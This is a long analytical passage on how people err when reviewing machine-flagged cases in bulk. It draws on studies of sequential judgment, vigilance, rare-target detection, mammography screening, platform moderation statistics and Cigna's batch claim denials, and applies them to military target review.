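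The timing helps distinguish contrast from a mistaken expectation. If good news on Monday had made investors expect bad news on Tuesday, the shares of companies due to report on Tuesday should have fallen on Monday. They did not move. The distortion appeared only once investors had the company's own figures to judge. Market prices, though, don't show how many investors made the error or how large it was in any one person.

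### Balancing the day's scores

The main evidence for narrow bracketing comes from interviews at an American business school. *Daily Horizons* (Simonsohn and Gino, 2013) analysed 9,323 interviews by 31 interviewers, who saw an average of 4.5 applicants per day of interviewing and scored each from 1 to 5. The interviewers met hundreds of applicants over the years, so a few strong ones in a morning should not have changed their idea of what was normal.

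The higher the average score an interviewer had already given that day, the lower the next score. A rise of one standard deviation in that average, or 0.75 points, lowered the next score by about 0.075. To make up for this, an applicant would have needed 30 more points on the GMAT, the business-school admission test, or 23 more months of work experience. Those equivalents make the effect sound larger than it is, because the test barely predicted interview scores, and even 100 more points on it was associated with an interview score only a quarter of a point higher. Of the 18 interviewers with enough data for a separate estimate, 17 gave lower scores when their earlier scores that day had been high, although the effect was statistically significant for only eight.

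Simonsohn and Gino argue that contrast between applicants does not explain the influence of earlier scores. Interviewers also rated five specific qualities, such as communication skills. If an eloquent applicant had made the next one seem inarticulate, the next one's communication score should have been lower, but there was no clear effect on any of the five ratings. The influence of earlier scores also grew during the day, as expected if interviewers want to balance their scores by the end of the day.

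Neither test is decisive. The regressions used the average of all earlier applicants that day, which would understate a contrast with only the most recent one. The consulting company's interviewers did show contrast within specific skills. Simonsohn and Gino concede that a contrast effect might also grow during the day. Some growth is simply arithmetic, because if each earlier applicant had the same small influence, the measured effect of their average would rise with their number. Radbruch and Schiprowski found that both the whole group and the previous candidate matter, which suggests that the two processes can occur together.

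Other researchers have disputed the data in some of Gino's other papers, so it matters where these data came from. Simonsohn described their source in a September 2023 entry for Many Co-Authors, a project in which Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers. He wrote that the university's admissions office supplied the data to Gino, who forwarded them to him in ten email attachments. Simonsohn still has the files and the data needed to reproduce the results, but has not posted them. He does not say in the entry who ran the original analysis.

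Simonsohn found no sign of tampering. All but one of the files were last saved when they were created, and the exception was last saved 14 minutes after its creation. Many of the named applicants had attended the university, but the admissions office no longer has the old records, and the former employee who provided them did not answer. Simonsohn thinks faking the effect would have been difficult "but far from impossible". The study is therefore reasonable evidence for narrow bracketing, though it would be a weak basis for the claim on its own.

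Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, studied 146,727 scores that 88 professional markers gave over five days to randomly assigned essays in a Chinese university entrance exam. The more high scores a marker had given among the last nine, the higher the next score tended to be, whereas narrow bracketing predicts a lower one. A marker whose standards drifted over the five days could produce this pattern without being influenced by any particular essay, but the result makes it hard to treat balancing high scores with low ones as a general habit. More experienced markers showed a weaker effect.

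### Seeing the last image in the next one

The strongest evidence for assimilation comes from quick visual judgments, which resemble confirming machine labels more than interviews do. Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021), in *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, tested 13 radiologists with grey shapes that stood in for tumours. Each shape appeared for half a second on part of a real breast X-ray. The radiologists then adjusted another shape until it matched what they had seen.

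The radiologists' answers shifted about 13 percent of the way toward the shape in the previous image. The radiologists also mistook a shape for the previous type 8 percent more often than chance would predict. Untrained students showed a shift of about the same size, so expertise did little to reduce the effect. However, the shapes were not real tumours, and radiologists normally look at an image for longer than the half second allowed in the test.

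A larger study, *Serial Dependence in Dermatological Judgments* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2023), analysed about 756,000 answers from 1,137 users of a medical app, mostly students, who labelled photographs of skin lesions benign or malignant. The users got about 19 percent wrong. When two successive lesions were moderately similar in how malignant they looked, the error rate rose by as much as 4.1 percentage points, and sensitivity (d′) fell by up to 0.20 from an overall 1.46. Images further back in the series had a weaker effect. The bias persisted even though users learned after every picture whether they had been right.

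Assimilation makes a person more willing to say "malignant" after some images and less willing after others. Over a long series, these shifts largely cancel out in the average criterion, c, but they still lower d′, which looks like a loss of skill. Contrast would have the same effect. Someone monitoring a reviewer could therefore see a steady approval rate and a steady average criterion while the reviewer's standard changed from one nomination to the next.

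### When to expect each direction

One theory is that people judge a case as closer to the previous one when they notice similarities between the two (assimilation), and as further from it when they notice differences (contrast). *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* describes an experiment in which judges gave successive gymnasts more similar scores if told the gymnasts came from the same country, and scores further apart if told they came from different countries.

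Results from real competitions have been less consistent. Researchers found assimilation in gymnastics scores at the 2004 Olympics and no effect at the 2009 world championships. Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, expected assimilation because synchronised divers look so alike, but found contrast. The contrast appeared only when Kramer analysed each round separately. With the rounds combined, the scores seemed to show assimilation, because divers attempted harder dives in later rounds and got lower marks for them. A round has only eight dives, and such short series tend to produce slightly negative correlations even when no score affects the next, so this is weaker evidence than the grant interviews.

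Similarity also seems to have opposite effects in different studies, producing assimilation between gymnasts but strengthening contrast between grant candidates. Both results may occur because a similar case comes to mind more easily, and the gap in quality then determines whether assimilation or contrast follows. In the grant data, contrast came mainly from large differences in quality, whereas judgments of skin images showed assimilation when the images differed moderately.

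Viewing time may matter too. *Opposing serial effects of stimulus and choice in speech perception* cites work suggesting that brief, faint images or sounds attract the next judgment, while long, strong ones repel it. Manassi and colleagues note that people who look at X-rays of fatty breast tissue for long enough see the next image as denser than it is. But viewing time can't be the whole explanation, because other experiments found attraction when people could look for as long as they liked. *Serial dependence predicts generalization in perceptual learning* reports a 15 percent pull toward the previous target, strongest when the present target was hard to see and the previous one was clear. A hazy satellite picture after a sharp one meets both conditions.

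The previous case can pull a judgment toward the last answer while pushing it away from the last image. In *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, people rated a face 0.21 points higher for each extra point they had given the previous face, while the attractiveness of the previous face itself pushed the rating the other way. *Laws of concatenated perception* similarly found that judgments shifted away from earlier images that needed no decision and toward earlier decisions. After approving a clear launcher, a reviewer may therefore see a truck as less like a launcher but still lean toward "approve" because that was the last answer.

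For target review, this evidence tentatively suggests assimilation when an analyst glances at a stream of similar, poor images to confirm labels. Contrast seems more likely when a reviewer spends minutes weighing cases that differ a lot in strength. The American officer's 45 seconds per target falls between the half-second X-rays and the 35-minute interviews, and nobody has tested which effect would be stronger at that pace.

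### One borderline nomination in different batches

Suppose a reviewer rates the strength of the evidence for each nomination from 0 to 10 and approves any rated 6 or above. The current nomination has a strength of 6. Assume that the contrast effect, σ, is 0.2 and that the reviewer's benchmark gives half its weight to the previous nomination and half to the rest of the batch, which averages 6. If the previous nomination had a strength of 10, the benchmark is 8 and the judged strength is 6 + 0.2 × (6 − 8) = 5.6, so the reviewer does not approve the current nomination.

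For assimilation, we assume the same 13 percent pull as for the radiologists. For narrow bracketing, we assume that the reviewer has approved nine of the ten nominations so far and lowers the next nomination's score by 0.1 for every ten percentage points by which the approved share exceeds the expected share.

| What came before | Process | Judged strength | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that matters | None | 6.0 | Approve |
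| A very strong nomination (10) | Contrast | 5.6 | Reject |
| A very weak nomination (2) | Contrast | 6.4 | Approve |
| A very strong nomination (10) | Assimilation | 6.5 | Approve |
| A very weak nomination (2) | Assimilation | 5.5 | Reject |
| Nine of ten approved, 60% expected | Narrow bracketing | 5.7 | Reject |
| Nine of ten approved, 90% expected | Narrow bracketing | 6.0 | Approve |

A reviewer who thinks it is normal to approve nine nominations in ten feels no pressure to reject after doing so. Narrow bracketing would then matter more after a run of rejections. A reviewer who trusts the software and has just rejected three nominations in a row may feel that something must be wrong and start approving weaker ones.

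Contrast with the previous case is most dangerous after a bad nomination. A nomination of strength 5.7 should fail, but after one of strength 2 it would seem to have a strength of 6.04 and pass. Software tends to repeat its mistakes, so a batch could contain one absurd error followed by several less obvious ones, which would look better by comparison.

The processes can also offset each other. If the reviewer had rejected only the very weak nomination out of ten, and it came last, contrast would add 0.4 to the borderline case. A reviewer who expected to approve 60 percent would then subtract 0.3, leaving the case at 6.1, and would approve it.

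### Proportionality has no fixed scale

Whether a picture shows a launcher is a question of fact, and another drone pass may settle it. Proportionality requires a judgment. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but it doesn't specify how to weigh the two. Staff can estimate civilian deaths for the commander, who must still decide whether that number is too high.

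The stock-market study suggests that contrast effects can occur even when people have an exact figure to judge. Investors knew exactly how far profits had beaten the forecast, but the previous day's news still affected how good they thought the result was. Hartzmark and Shue also cite a 1976 experiment by Pepitone and DiNubile in which people judged crimes less severe after reading about much worse ones.

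A strike expected to kill five civilians could look restrained in the same way after one expected to kill thirty. With the weights from the worked example and an average of five deaths in the rest of the batch, the benchmark would be 17.5 deaths, and the five deaths would feel like 2.5. If most of the day's strikes were expected to kill many civilians, the benchmark would stay high even if the previous case was not extreme. Contrast could also make a commander stricter, since killing a junior fighter may seem less worthwhile right after a strike on a senior one.

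Narrow bracketing would lead to a different mistake. A commander who had approved several strikes expected to cause heavy civilian harm might refuse the next one to balance the day's decisions, although the law requires a separate judgment about each attack.

These errors would be harder to correct than errors of identification, because no later photograph can show that five deaths were excessive. The previous candidate influenced the grant evaluators' votes even though they had written criteria and could revise every rating at the end of the weekend, whereas a commander cannot revise a decision after the strike.

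## Long watches, rare errors and missed unsound nominations

If nine in ten of the software's nominations are sound, the reviewer's main task is to find the unsound one. The work then resembles breast screening or baggage inspection, in which people look through a long series of ordinary images for a rare abnormal one. Two effects can make them miss more of the abnormal images. In a *vigilance decrement*, they detect fewer the longer they have been on watch. In a *prevalence effect*, they miss a larger share because such images are rare, even when they are fresh. Researchers would call a reviewer's rejection of an unsound nomination a *hit* and the rejection of a sound one a *false alarm*.

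### Mackworth's clock

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) traces the research to 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They noticed fewer jumps after the first half hour. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the 75 years of work that followed and note that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but not by urging people to pay attention.

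The decline depends heavily on the task. Donald Broadbent, another British psychologist, concluded in 1971 that people detect fewer signals over time if the signals are brief, but not if they stay in view. The decline also depends on how fast items arrive and whether people must compare each one with a standard held in memory. Raja Parasuraman tested these two features together in the 1970s. Some listeners had to notice a tone hidden in a burst of noise, while others had to notice when a tone was slightly louder than usual, which meant remembering the usual loudness. He played 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Hits and false alarms declined in every group, but sensitivity fell only among people who compared tones from memory at the faster rate.

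Most target review lacks some of these features. A nomination usually stays on the screen until the reviewer clicks, and even the 3.6 seconds per case implied by the American army's goal is slower than Parasuraman's fast rate of one sound every two seconds. Reviewers often do compare an image with a launcher or truck from memory, though a reference picture beside the nomination would reduce that burden. An analyst who watches live drone video for a civilian entering a building has a task much more like that of Mackworth's observers. Lifeguards do too, and *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) reports that within ten minutes they become significantly worse at spotting drowning swimmers, whatever their experience.

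### Sensitivity, criterion or looking away

Researchers disagreed from the start about what declines during a long watch. In 1963 Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers came to demand more evidence before reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found a loss of sensitivity. A 1977 review mostly supported Broadbent's finding. A larger 1995 review by Judi See and others covered 138 experimental conditions across many kinds of task and found an average loss of sensitivity of 0.71 standard deviations.

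Some of that loss may come from the way researchers calculate it. Suppose an observer's true sensitivity stays at 3 while the criterion rises from 1.0 early in the watch to 1.5 later. The hit rate falls from 69 to 50 percent and the false-alarm rate from 0.6 to 0.1 percent. With only 100 non-signals in each period, the observer may well make no false alarms in either, and a common correction replaces zero with half a false alarm, a rate of 0.5 percent. Calculated sensitivity then falls from 3.1 to 2.6, even though true sensitivity is constant.

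Thomson and colleagues showed this problem in an experiment where people watched for the names of four-legged animals. Some of the other words were near misses, such as animals without four legs, and these produced more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers scored all the words together, but only the criterion changed when they compared the targets with just the near misses. Critics replied that Thomson's team ignored much of the earlier literature. Klein and Feltmate agree, and think that rejecting sensitivity loss completely goes too far.

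People may also stop looking for a while. Someone who daydreams for ten minutes makes no hits and no false alarms, and the formulas can then give a higher criterion and lower sensitivity. When researchers allowed for such lapses in one large data set, they found evidence for lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity. The rise in the criterion is better established than the loss of sensitivity.

Changing expectations, rather than tiredness, could explain that rise. Observers often begin a session expecting more signals than there are, then report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. A reviewer new to an accurate system could therefore become more inclined to approve over the first hour just by learning that most nominations are sound.

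### The effect of rarity

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested the effect of target rarity alone, using pictures somewhat like baggage X-rays. People missed 7 percent of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the test by having people look for a tool in blurred pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. People missed 10 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 19 percent when a tenth did and 31 percent when a fiftieth did. Another group, who could press a key to correct their previous answer, missed only 4, 10 and 10 percent at the same three frequencies. Many of the misses were therefore slips, in which people saw the tool just after they pressed "absent". A reviewer repeatedly clicking "accept" could make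 the same slip, and an undo button would help only if the strike had not yet gone ahead.

Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that rarity has no effect when people can correct themselves is too strong. The miss rate still rose from 4 to 10 percent when targets were rare, and a study with ten people per group could not show that this difference was due to chance. Their participants also took less than three seconds per picture. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to a different lapse, mind wandering, based on a study of 60 people who searched for either common or rare targets.

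In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people raised their criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity hardly changed. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The average shift is probably an overestimate, because small studies reported the largest shifts and Caruso and colleagues could not get usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

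There is less evidence from professionals at work. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which newly trained airport screeners searched five sets of bags. Banned objects were rare in all but the fourth set. The screeners were better at detecting them in that set, and the improvement carried over to the last one, although practice may have contributed. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a researcher who tested radiologists estimates that rarity may account for about half of the cancers they miss. But a 2003 study that Fleck and Mitroff cite found that rarity had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy.

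The rarity of each kind of fault also matters. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2014) used millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players inspect luggage. Players found 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Software that is wrong in one case in ten may still make some mistakes very rarely, such as labelling an ambulance as a launcher, and a reviewer who is good at catching its usual errors could miss those.

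A reviewer might instead see the task as confirming launchers in a list made up almost entirely of launchers. The prediction stays the same. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes an experiment in which 98 percent of simulated bags contained a target. People became too ready to say a target was present, so false alarms rose, which in target review would mean more unsound approvals. Their "present" answers, though very frequent, did not get faster, so a reviewer may become more willing to approve without visibly hurrying.

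### How strict should a reviewer be?

Demanding more evidence of a rare fault can be the right thing to do. Let x be the evidence of a fault in one nomination, measured from the midpoint between the average sound nomination and the average unsound one. In the standard model, evidence of strength x is e^(d′x) times as likely to come from an unsound nomination as from a sound one. Multiplying this by the share of unsound nominations divided by the share of sound ones gives the odds that the nomination is unsound. The reviewer should reject when those odds, multiplied by the cost of missing an unsound nomination, exceed the cost of rejecting a sound one. The best criterion is therefore

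c = (1/d′) × ln [ (share sound / share unsound) × (cost of a wrongful rejection / cost of a missed unsound nomination) ]

The reviewer catches a share Φ(d′/2 − c) of the unsound nominations and wrongly rejects a share Φ(−d′/2 − c) of the sound ones, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

If half the nominations are unsound and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best criterion for a reviewer with a d′ of 2 is zero, and the reviewer catches 84 percent of the unsound ones. If only 10 percent are unsound, the best criterion rises to ln(9)/2, or about 1.10, and the catch rate falls to 46 percent, although the reviewer's skill is unchanged.

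| Share unsound | Cost of a missed unsound nomination, relative to a wrongful rejection | Best criterion | Unsound nominations caught | Sound nominations wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 9 | 1.20 | 42% | 1.4% |

The stricter demand for evidence reduces total errors, so it is the better choice if both kinds of error are equally serious. In 100 nominations, 10 of them unsound, a reviewer with a criterion of 1.10 makes about seven mistakes, compared with 16 at a criterion of zero. But five of the seven are approvals of unsound nominations. If each of those is nine times as serious as a wrongful rejection, that exactly offsets the nine-to-one rarity of unsound nominations, and the best criterion returns to zero. If only 1 percent of nominations were unsound, a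 wrongful approval would have to be 99 times as serious for the best criterion to be zero.

Whether a reviewer is too lenient therefore depends on how much worse we judge it to be to approve a strike on the wrong person than to let a real target go. Treating the first error as nine times worse seems low when approving an unsound nomination would kill a family. An armed force that chose a high ratio would have to accept the resulting wrongful rejections, about 14 in every 100 nominations in this example. Commanders who press for faster approvals are in effect choosing a lower ratio.

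Instructions alone may not get people to adopt the right criterion. Fleck and Mitroff told their participants that it was imperative to miss nothing and warned them against answering "absent" automatically, but the miss rate still tripled. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) lists other remedies that failed in experiments by Wolfe's team, including responding more slowly and searching in pairs. Only short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback increased detection, but they also increased false alarms.

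### When a rare category grows

Another line of research predicts the reverse. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues showed people a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purplish dots blue. They also saw threat in milder faces once threatening faces became rare. This widening of a category as examples of it become scarce is called *prevalence-induced concept change*.

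Suppose an update makes targeting software more accurate, so that reviewers see fewer blatant mistakes. If their idea of a "faulty" nomination widens, they will reject nominations for flaws they would once have overlooked, such as a little blur or a missing second source. Their criterion for calling a nomination faulty would fall, whereas the prevalence effect would raise it. They would catch more of the remaining unsound nominations but also reject sound ones more often.

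Feedback seems to determine which of the two effects occurs. People who are told after every answer that there was nothing to find learn that targets are rare and become less willing to report one. Without feedback, as Caruso and colleagues explain, a long run of "no" answers may make people doubt their idea of the target, so they widen it. Lyu and colleagues produced both effects in the same kind of categorisation task by giving or withholding feedback. Their later paper, *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), tested how novices and experts tell cancerous blood cells from healthy ones. With feedback, both groups became stricter about calling a cell cancerous when such cells were rare. Without it, neither group shifted significantly. In studies of this kind, withholding feedback has usually removed the prevalence effect without reversing it.

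People can learn how rare faults are without feedback on individual decisions, so the fact that targeting staff rarely learn whether a particular approval was correct does not necessarily favour concept change. Fleck and Mitroff told participants before each set how common the targets would be, gave no feedback, and still found a strong prevalence effect. The officers who used Lavender said the army knew it was wrong in about one case in ten, and any reviewer who has heard such a figure already expects few faults. The kind of fault probably matters as well. Reviewers are more likely to miss a child at the edge of a picture when such cases are rare. But deciding whether someone's links to an armed group are too weak to justify an attack means judging where a category ends, and a reviewer might become stricter about that as weak cases get rarer.

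### A million mammograms in two orders

Breast screening in England offers the largest test of long review sessions in real work. Two qualified readers separately examine each woman's X-rays and decide whether to recall her for more tests. They work through batches, traditionally in the same order. If readers' attention fades, both will be least attentive to the same women's X-rays. Reversing the order for one reader should give every case a fresh reader.

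*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial of whether two readers detect more cancers when they review a batch in opposite orders. The trial covered 1,194,147 women at 46 screening centres, with 360 readers and 37,688 batches with a median of 35 cases. The readers detected cancer in 0.88 percent of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87 percent when they worked in the same order. Rates of detection, recall and disagreement between readers did not differ significantly.

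The trial was large enough to rule out the benefit that earlier records had suggested. Those records, from eight centres, had suggested that reversing the order would find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, but the trial's 95 percent interval runs from −0.02 to 0.04 points. In 30 of the centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision, but the null result was the same in the 16 centres that prevented this.

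Reversing the order did not help because individual readers detected cancer at almost the same rate at the first and fortieth cases, so there was no decline to correct. Their recall rate, however, fell from 6.4 percent to 4.6 percent. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it is consistent with *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), which found that seven readers at one centre recalled more cases in the first ten after a break than in the next ten.

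A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for performance to decline. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, therefore joined batches that a reader had examined without a break of at least 20 minutes between them. To count misses, they included cancers that appeared within three years of a clear result. Over 200 consecutive cases, more than two hours' work for most readers, the recall rate fell from 4.7 to 3.2 percent and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. They found no significant loss of detection. Recalls fell whether readers took the cases forwards or backwards, so easier cases at the end cannot explain the fall.

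Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that readers suffer no vigilance decrement, which goes slightly beyond their data. They estimate that the odds of detecting a cancer change by a factor of 0.998 for every five extra cases, with an interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, that compounds to a fall of 8 percent, with an interval from a 21 percent fall to a 3 percent rise. They contrast their results with Norwegian records on 610,104 women, which showed 5 percent fewer detected cancers over the first 100 cases. The English estimate over 100 cases is a 4 percent fall, so the two countries may not differ. In both countries, false recalls fell much more than detections.

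### What the screening results imply for reviewers

Mammogram readers spend a median of 36 seconds on each case, about as long as the American officer who spent 45 seconds on a target. If a cancer is treated as the equivalent of an unsound nomination, a recall is the equivalent of a rejection. The fall in recalls is then the best real-world evidence that people drift toward approval when they check images quickly. In England the fall seemed to be an improvement, since only about a fifth of the women recalled had cancer and most of the recalls that disappeared were false alarms.

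A reviewer of nominations might fare worse than the mammogram readers, because the damage depends on where the criterion starts. Suppose the reviewer with a d′ of 2 checks 100 nominations, 10 of them unsound, and the criterion rises by 0.3 over the session. If it starts at zero, the reviewer approves 0.8 more unsound nominations and wrongly rejects 5.6 fewer sound ones. If it starts at 1.10, the reviewer approves 1.2 more unsound nominations and wrongly rejects only 0.9 fewer sound ones. The mammogram readers began by recalling women on slight signs of cancer, so they could start to require stronger evidence with less harm than a reviewer who rejects very little to begin with.

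Mammogram readers also chose their own pace and breaks, which reviewers would not be able to do during bursts of nominations. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a field study of 22 airport baggage screeners whose performance showed little sign of decline when bags arrived at a low or medium rate, but fell over time when the rate was high.

### Screening with a machine's opinion on the screen

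Many screeners now see software's assessment of a case before they give their own. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports that German radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds looking at cases the software had tagged as normal, 30 seconds at those it left unclassified, and 99 seconds at "safety net" cases, in which it warned of a suspicious area.

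Looking only briefly at the tagged cases may have been reasonable. They made up 57 percent of all cases, and even if the radiologists had read none of them, they would still have found 17 percent more cancers per woman screened than the group without AI. But a tag changes how likely a reader thinks cancer is in each case, and so probably how much evidence the reader needs to report it. If a targeting screen displayed a confidence score, reviewers would be encouraged to divide their effort in the same way, and would give the least attention to unsound nominations that the software scored highly.

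In laboratory work, Patterson and Kunar (2024) describe in *The message matters* how computer aids for reading mammograms help when they are right but increase both misses and false alarms when they are wrong. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) found that people rely more on automated face matching when they have to hurry.

Warnings about the aid's mistakes have had mixed results. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023), strong warnings reduced false alarms but not misses when cancers were rare. This is more encouraging for target review than for medicine, because agreeing with a machine that has wrongly marked healthy tissue resembles approving an unsound nomination. The comparison is loose, though, because those participants expected cancers to be rare, whereas a reviewer expects most nominations to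 be right. In Kunar's *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), people who searched each image before seeing the machine's marks missed fewer cancers without raising more false alarms. A targeting screen could copy this only by hiding the software's label until the reviewer had said what the object was.

Seeing the machine fail may help reviewers catch errors for a very short time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. When a task with a hidden defect came immediately after an obvious failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but the gambler's fallacy would predict the opposite pattern, with reviewers least suspicious just after rejecting a nomination. Participants who missed a defect were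 often highly confident in their answers, and seeing the results of the previous round did not reduce their confidence.

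## Content moderation and insurance claims as examples of reviewing machine flags in bulk

Content moderators and the doctors who check insurance claims mostly see cases that software or a complaint has already picked out, so their work is closer to target review than that of mammogram readers, who usually look at every woman's X-rays. Their work also leaves public records, because European law makes large platforms publish moderation figures and American patients have sued an insurer whose doctors reportedly spent about a second on each denial.

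### A moderation queue from flag to appeal

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires companies to file a record of each moderation decision that affects a user. For *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected 630 million records that eight platforms sent to an EU database in the second half of 2025, or about 40 a second.

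Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes how software compares a post with known violations and estimates how likely the post is to break a rule. Users can also report posts. The software removes many posts by itself and sends others to a moderator.

These posts are prioritized by how severe the harm could be, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to be violations, so moderators don't see cases in random order. If moderators removed fewer posts late in a shift, that might be because the worst posts had come first.

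In some regions the moderator's screen can highlight slurs and the names of dangerous organisations, and explain difficult words. A moderator who finds a violation labels the post with the rule it breaks, and Meta trains its software on these labels. If moderators agree with the software out of habit, this training will reinforce its mistakes.

At Meta, people review all notices of illegal content. The median time from notice to first action was 9.2 hours, but most of that was presumably waiting, and Meta's published times don't show how long a moderator looks at a post.

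Meta then audits random samples of decisions by both moderators and software. Users can complain if Meta removes their post or leaves up one they reported, and half of these complaints get a decision within 54 minutes. Some users can then go to Meta's Oversight Board or to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, hears disputes about Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and other platforms, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

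### What the accuracy figures count

In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the EU, 81 percent of them automatically. Users made 2.25 million complaints about removals, and Facebook restored 786,000 items after complaints. That is 35 percent of the complaints but only about 3 percent of the removals, so how accurate the moderation appears depends on which total is used.

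Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1 percent of all content on Facebook and Instagram. This denominator makes the error rate look lowest because almost all of that content was never considered for removal. If a platform removed 0.2 percent of its content and half of those removals were mistakes, wrongful removals would still be only 0.1 percent of all content.

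TikTok reported that 97.6 percent of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 proved correct, according to Social Media Today. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) covers only decisions that users contested.

| Figure | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1% wrongly removed | Everything posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter | Meta |
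| 4.1% later reversed | Automated actions on Facebook and Instagram | Meta |
| 97.6% confirmed correct | TikTok's automated decisions | Social Media Today |
| 30% reversed | 165 million decisions that users appealed to the platforms | European Commission |
| 52% overturned | Disputes that outside bodies closed in the first half of 2025 | European Commission |

People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so the last two rows overstate the error rate among all decisions. The reversal rate among automated actions excludes mistakes that nobody contested. Errors also include leaving up posts that should have been removed. Euronews (2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe overturned 70 percent of 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech.

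None of these figures measures moderators alone. Facebook's figures for each rule come closer, because automation made 94 percent of nudity removals but only 15 percent of bullying removals. Facebook restored items after 55 percent of complaints about nudity removals and 17 percent of complaints about bullying removals. Moderators may be more accurate than the software, but the gap may also arise because nudity is easier to judge on a second look, or because staff overrule software more readily than they overrule a colleague. Spam doesn't fit the pattern, since automation made 99 percent of the removals but the restoration rate was only 27 percent.

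Outsiders can't yet reliably tell from the EU database which moderation decisions a person made. Trujillo and colleagues found data problems at all eight platforms, and X took a median of 31 days to file a record. They also cite earlier work in which Facebook, Instagram and X reported heavy use of fully automated moderation but did not mark the matching database records as fully automated.

The accuracy figures are not broken down by hour of the shift or place in the queue either, so they provide no evidence about order effects or fatigue. The study of app users labelling skin lesions is better evidence of how labelling a series of pictures affects people.

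### Cigna's batches of denials

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a system that the American health insurer Cigna uses to check claims. When a doctor bills for a test, the software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for it. If it isn't, the software sends the claim to a doctor employed by Cigna to sign the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

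That average may not describe how long anyone looked at a claim. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that directors signed denials in batches, and that signing 50 took ten seconds. If so, the directors did not make a series of separate judgments in which one claim could influence the next.

Tiredness probably doesn't explain the speed. One director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, that would take about 40 hours, or an hour per working day. As with the reported 20 seconds per Lavender target, the pace seems to have come from how superiors set up the work.

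The counts and the average come from company documents, but the account of batch signing comes from interviews with former staff, most of them anonymous. The former staff also described the financial motive for it. An ordinary review, in which a nurse screened the claim before a director looked at it, could cost a few hundred dollars, as much as many of the tests, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay the claim.

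Directors received a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled. Cigna also timed slower kinds of review. A later ProPublica article, reposted by the doctors' group PNHP, reports that company dashboards showed a time of four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. A colleague recalled directors complaining that they couldn't do the job well in that time, though this too comes from an interview.

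Cigna disputes ProPublica's account. According to the company, the software automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks, and the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. The review comes after treatment, so it does not stop patients from getting care, and their doctors can appeal or resubmit a claim with a different diagnosis code. But the dispute is about the other 6 percent, and Cigna did not say in its reply how often directors overruled the software on those claims.

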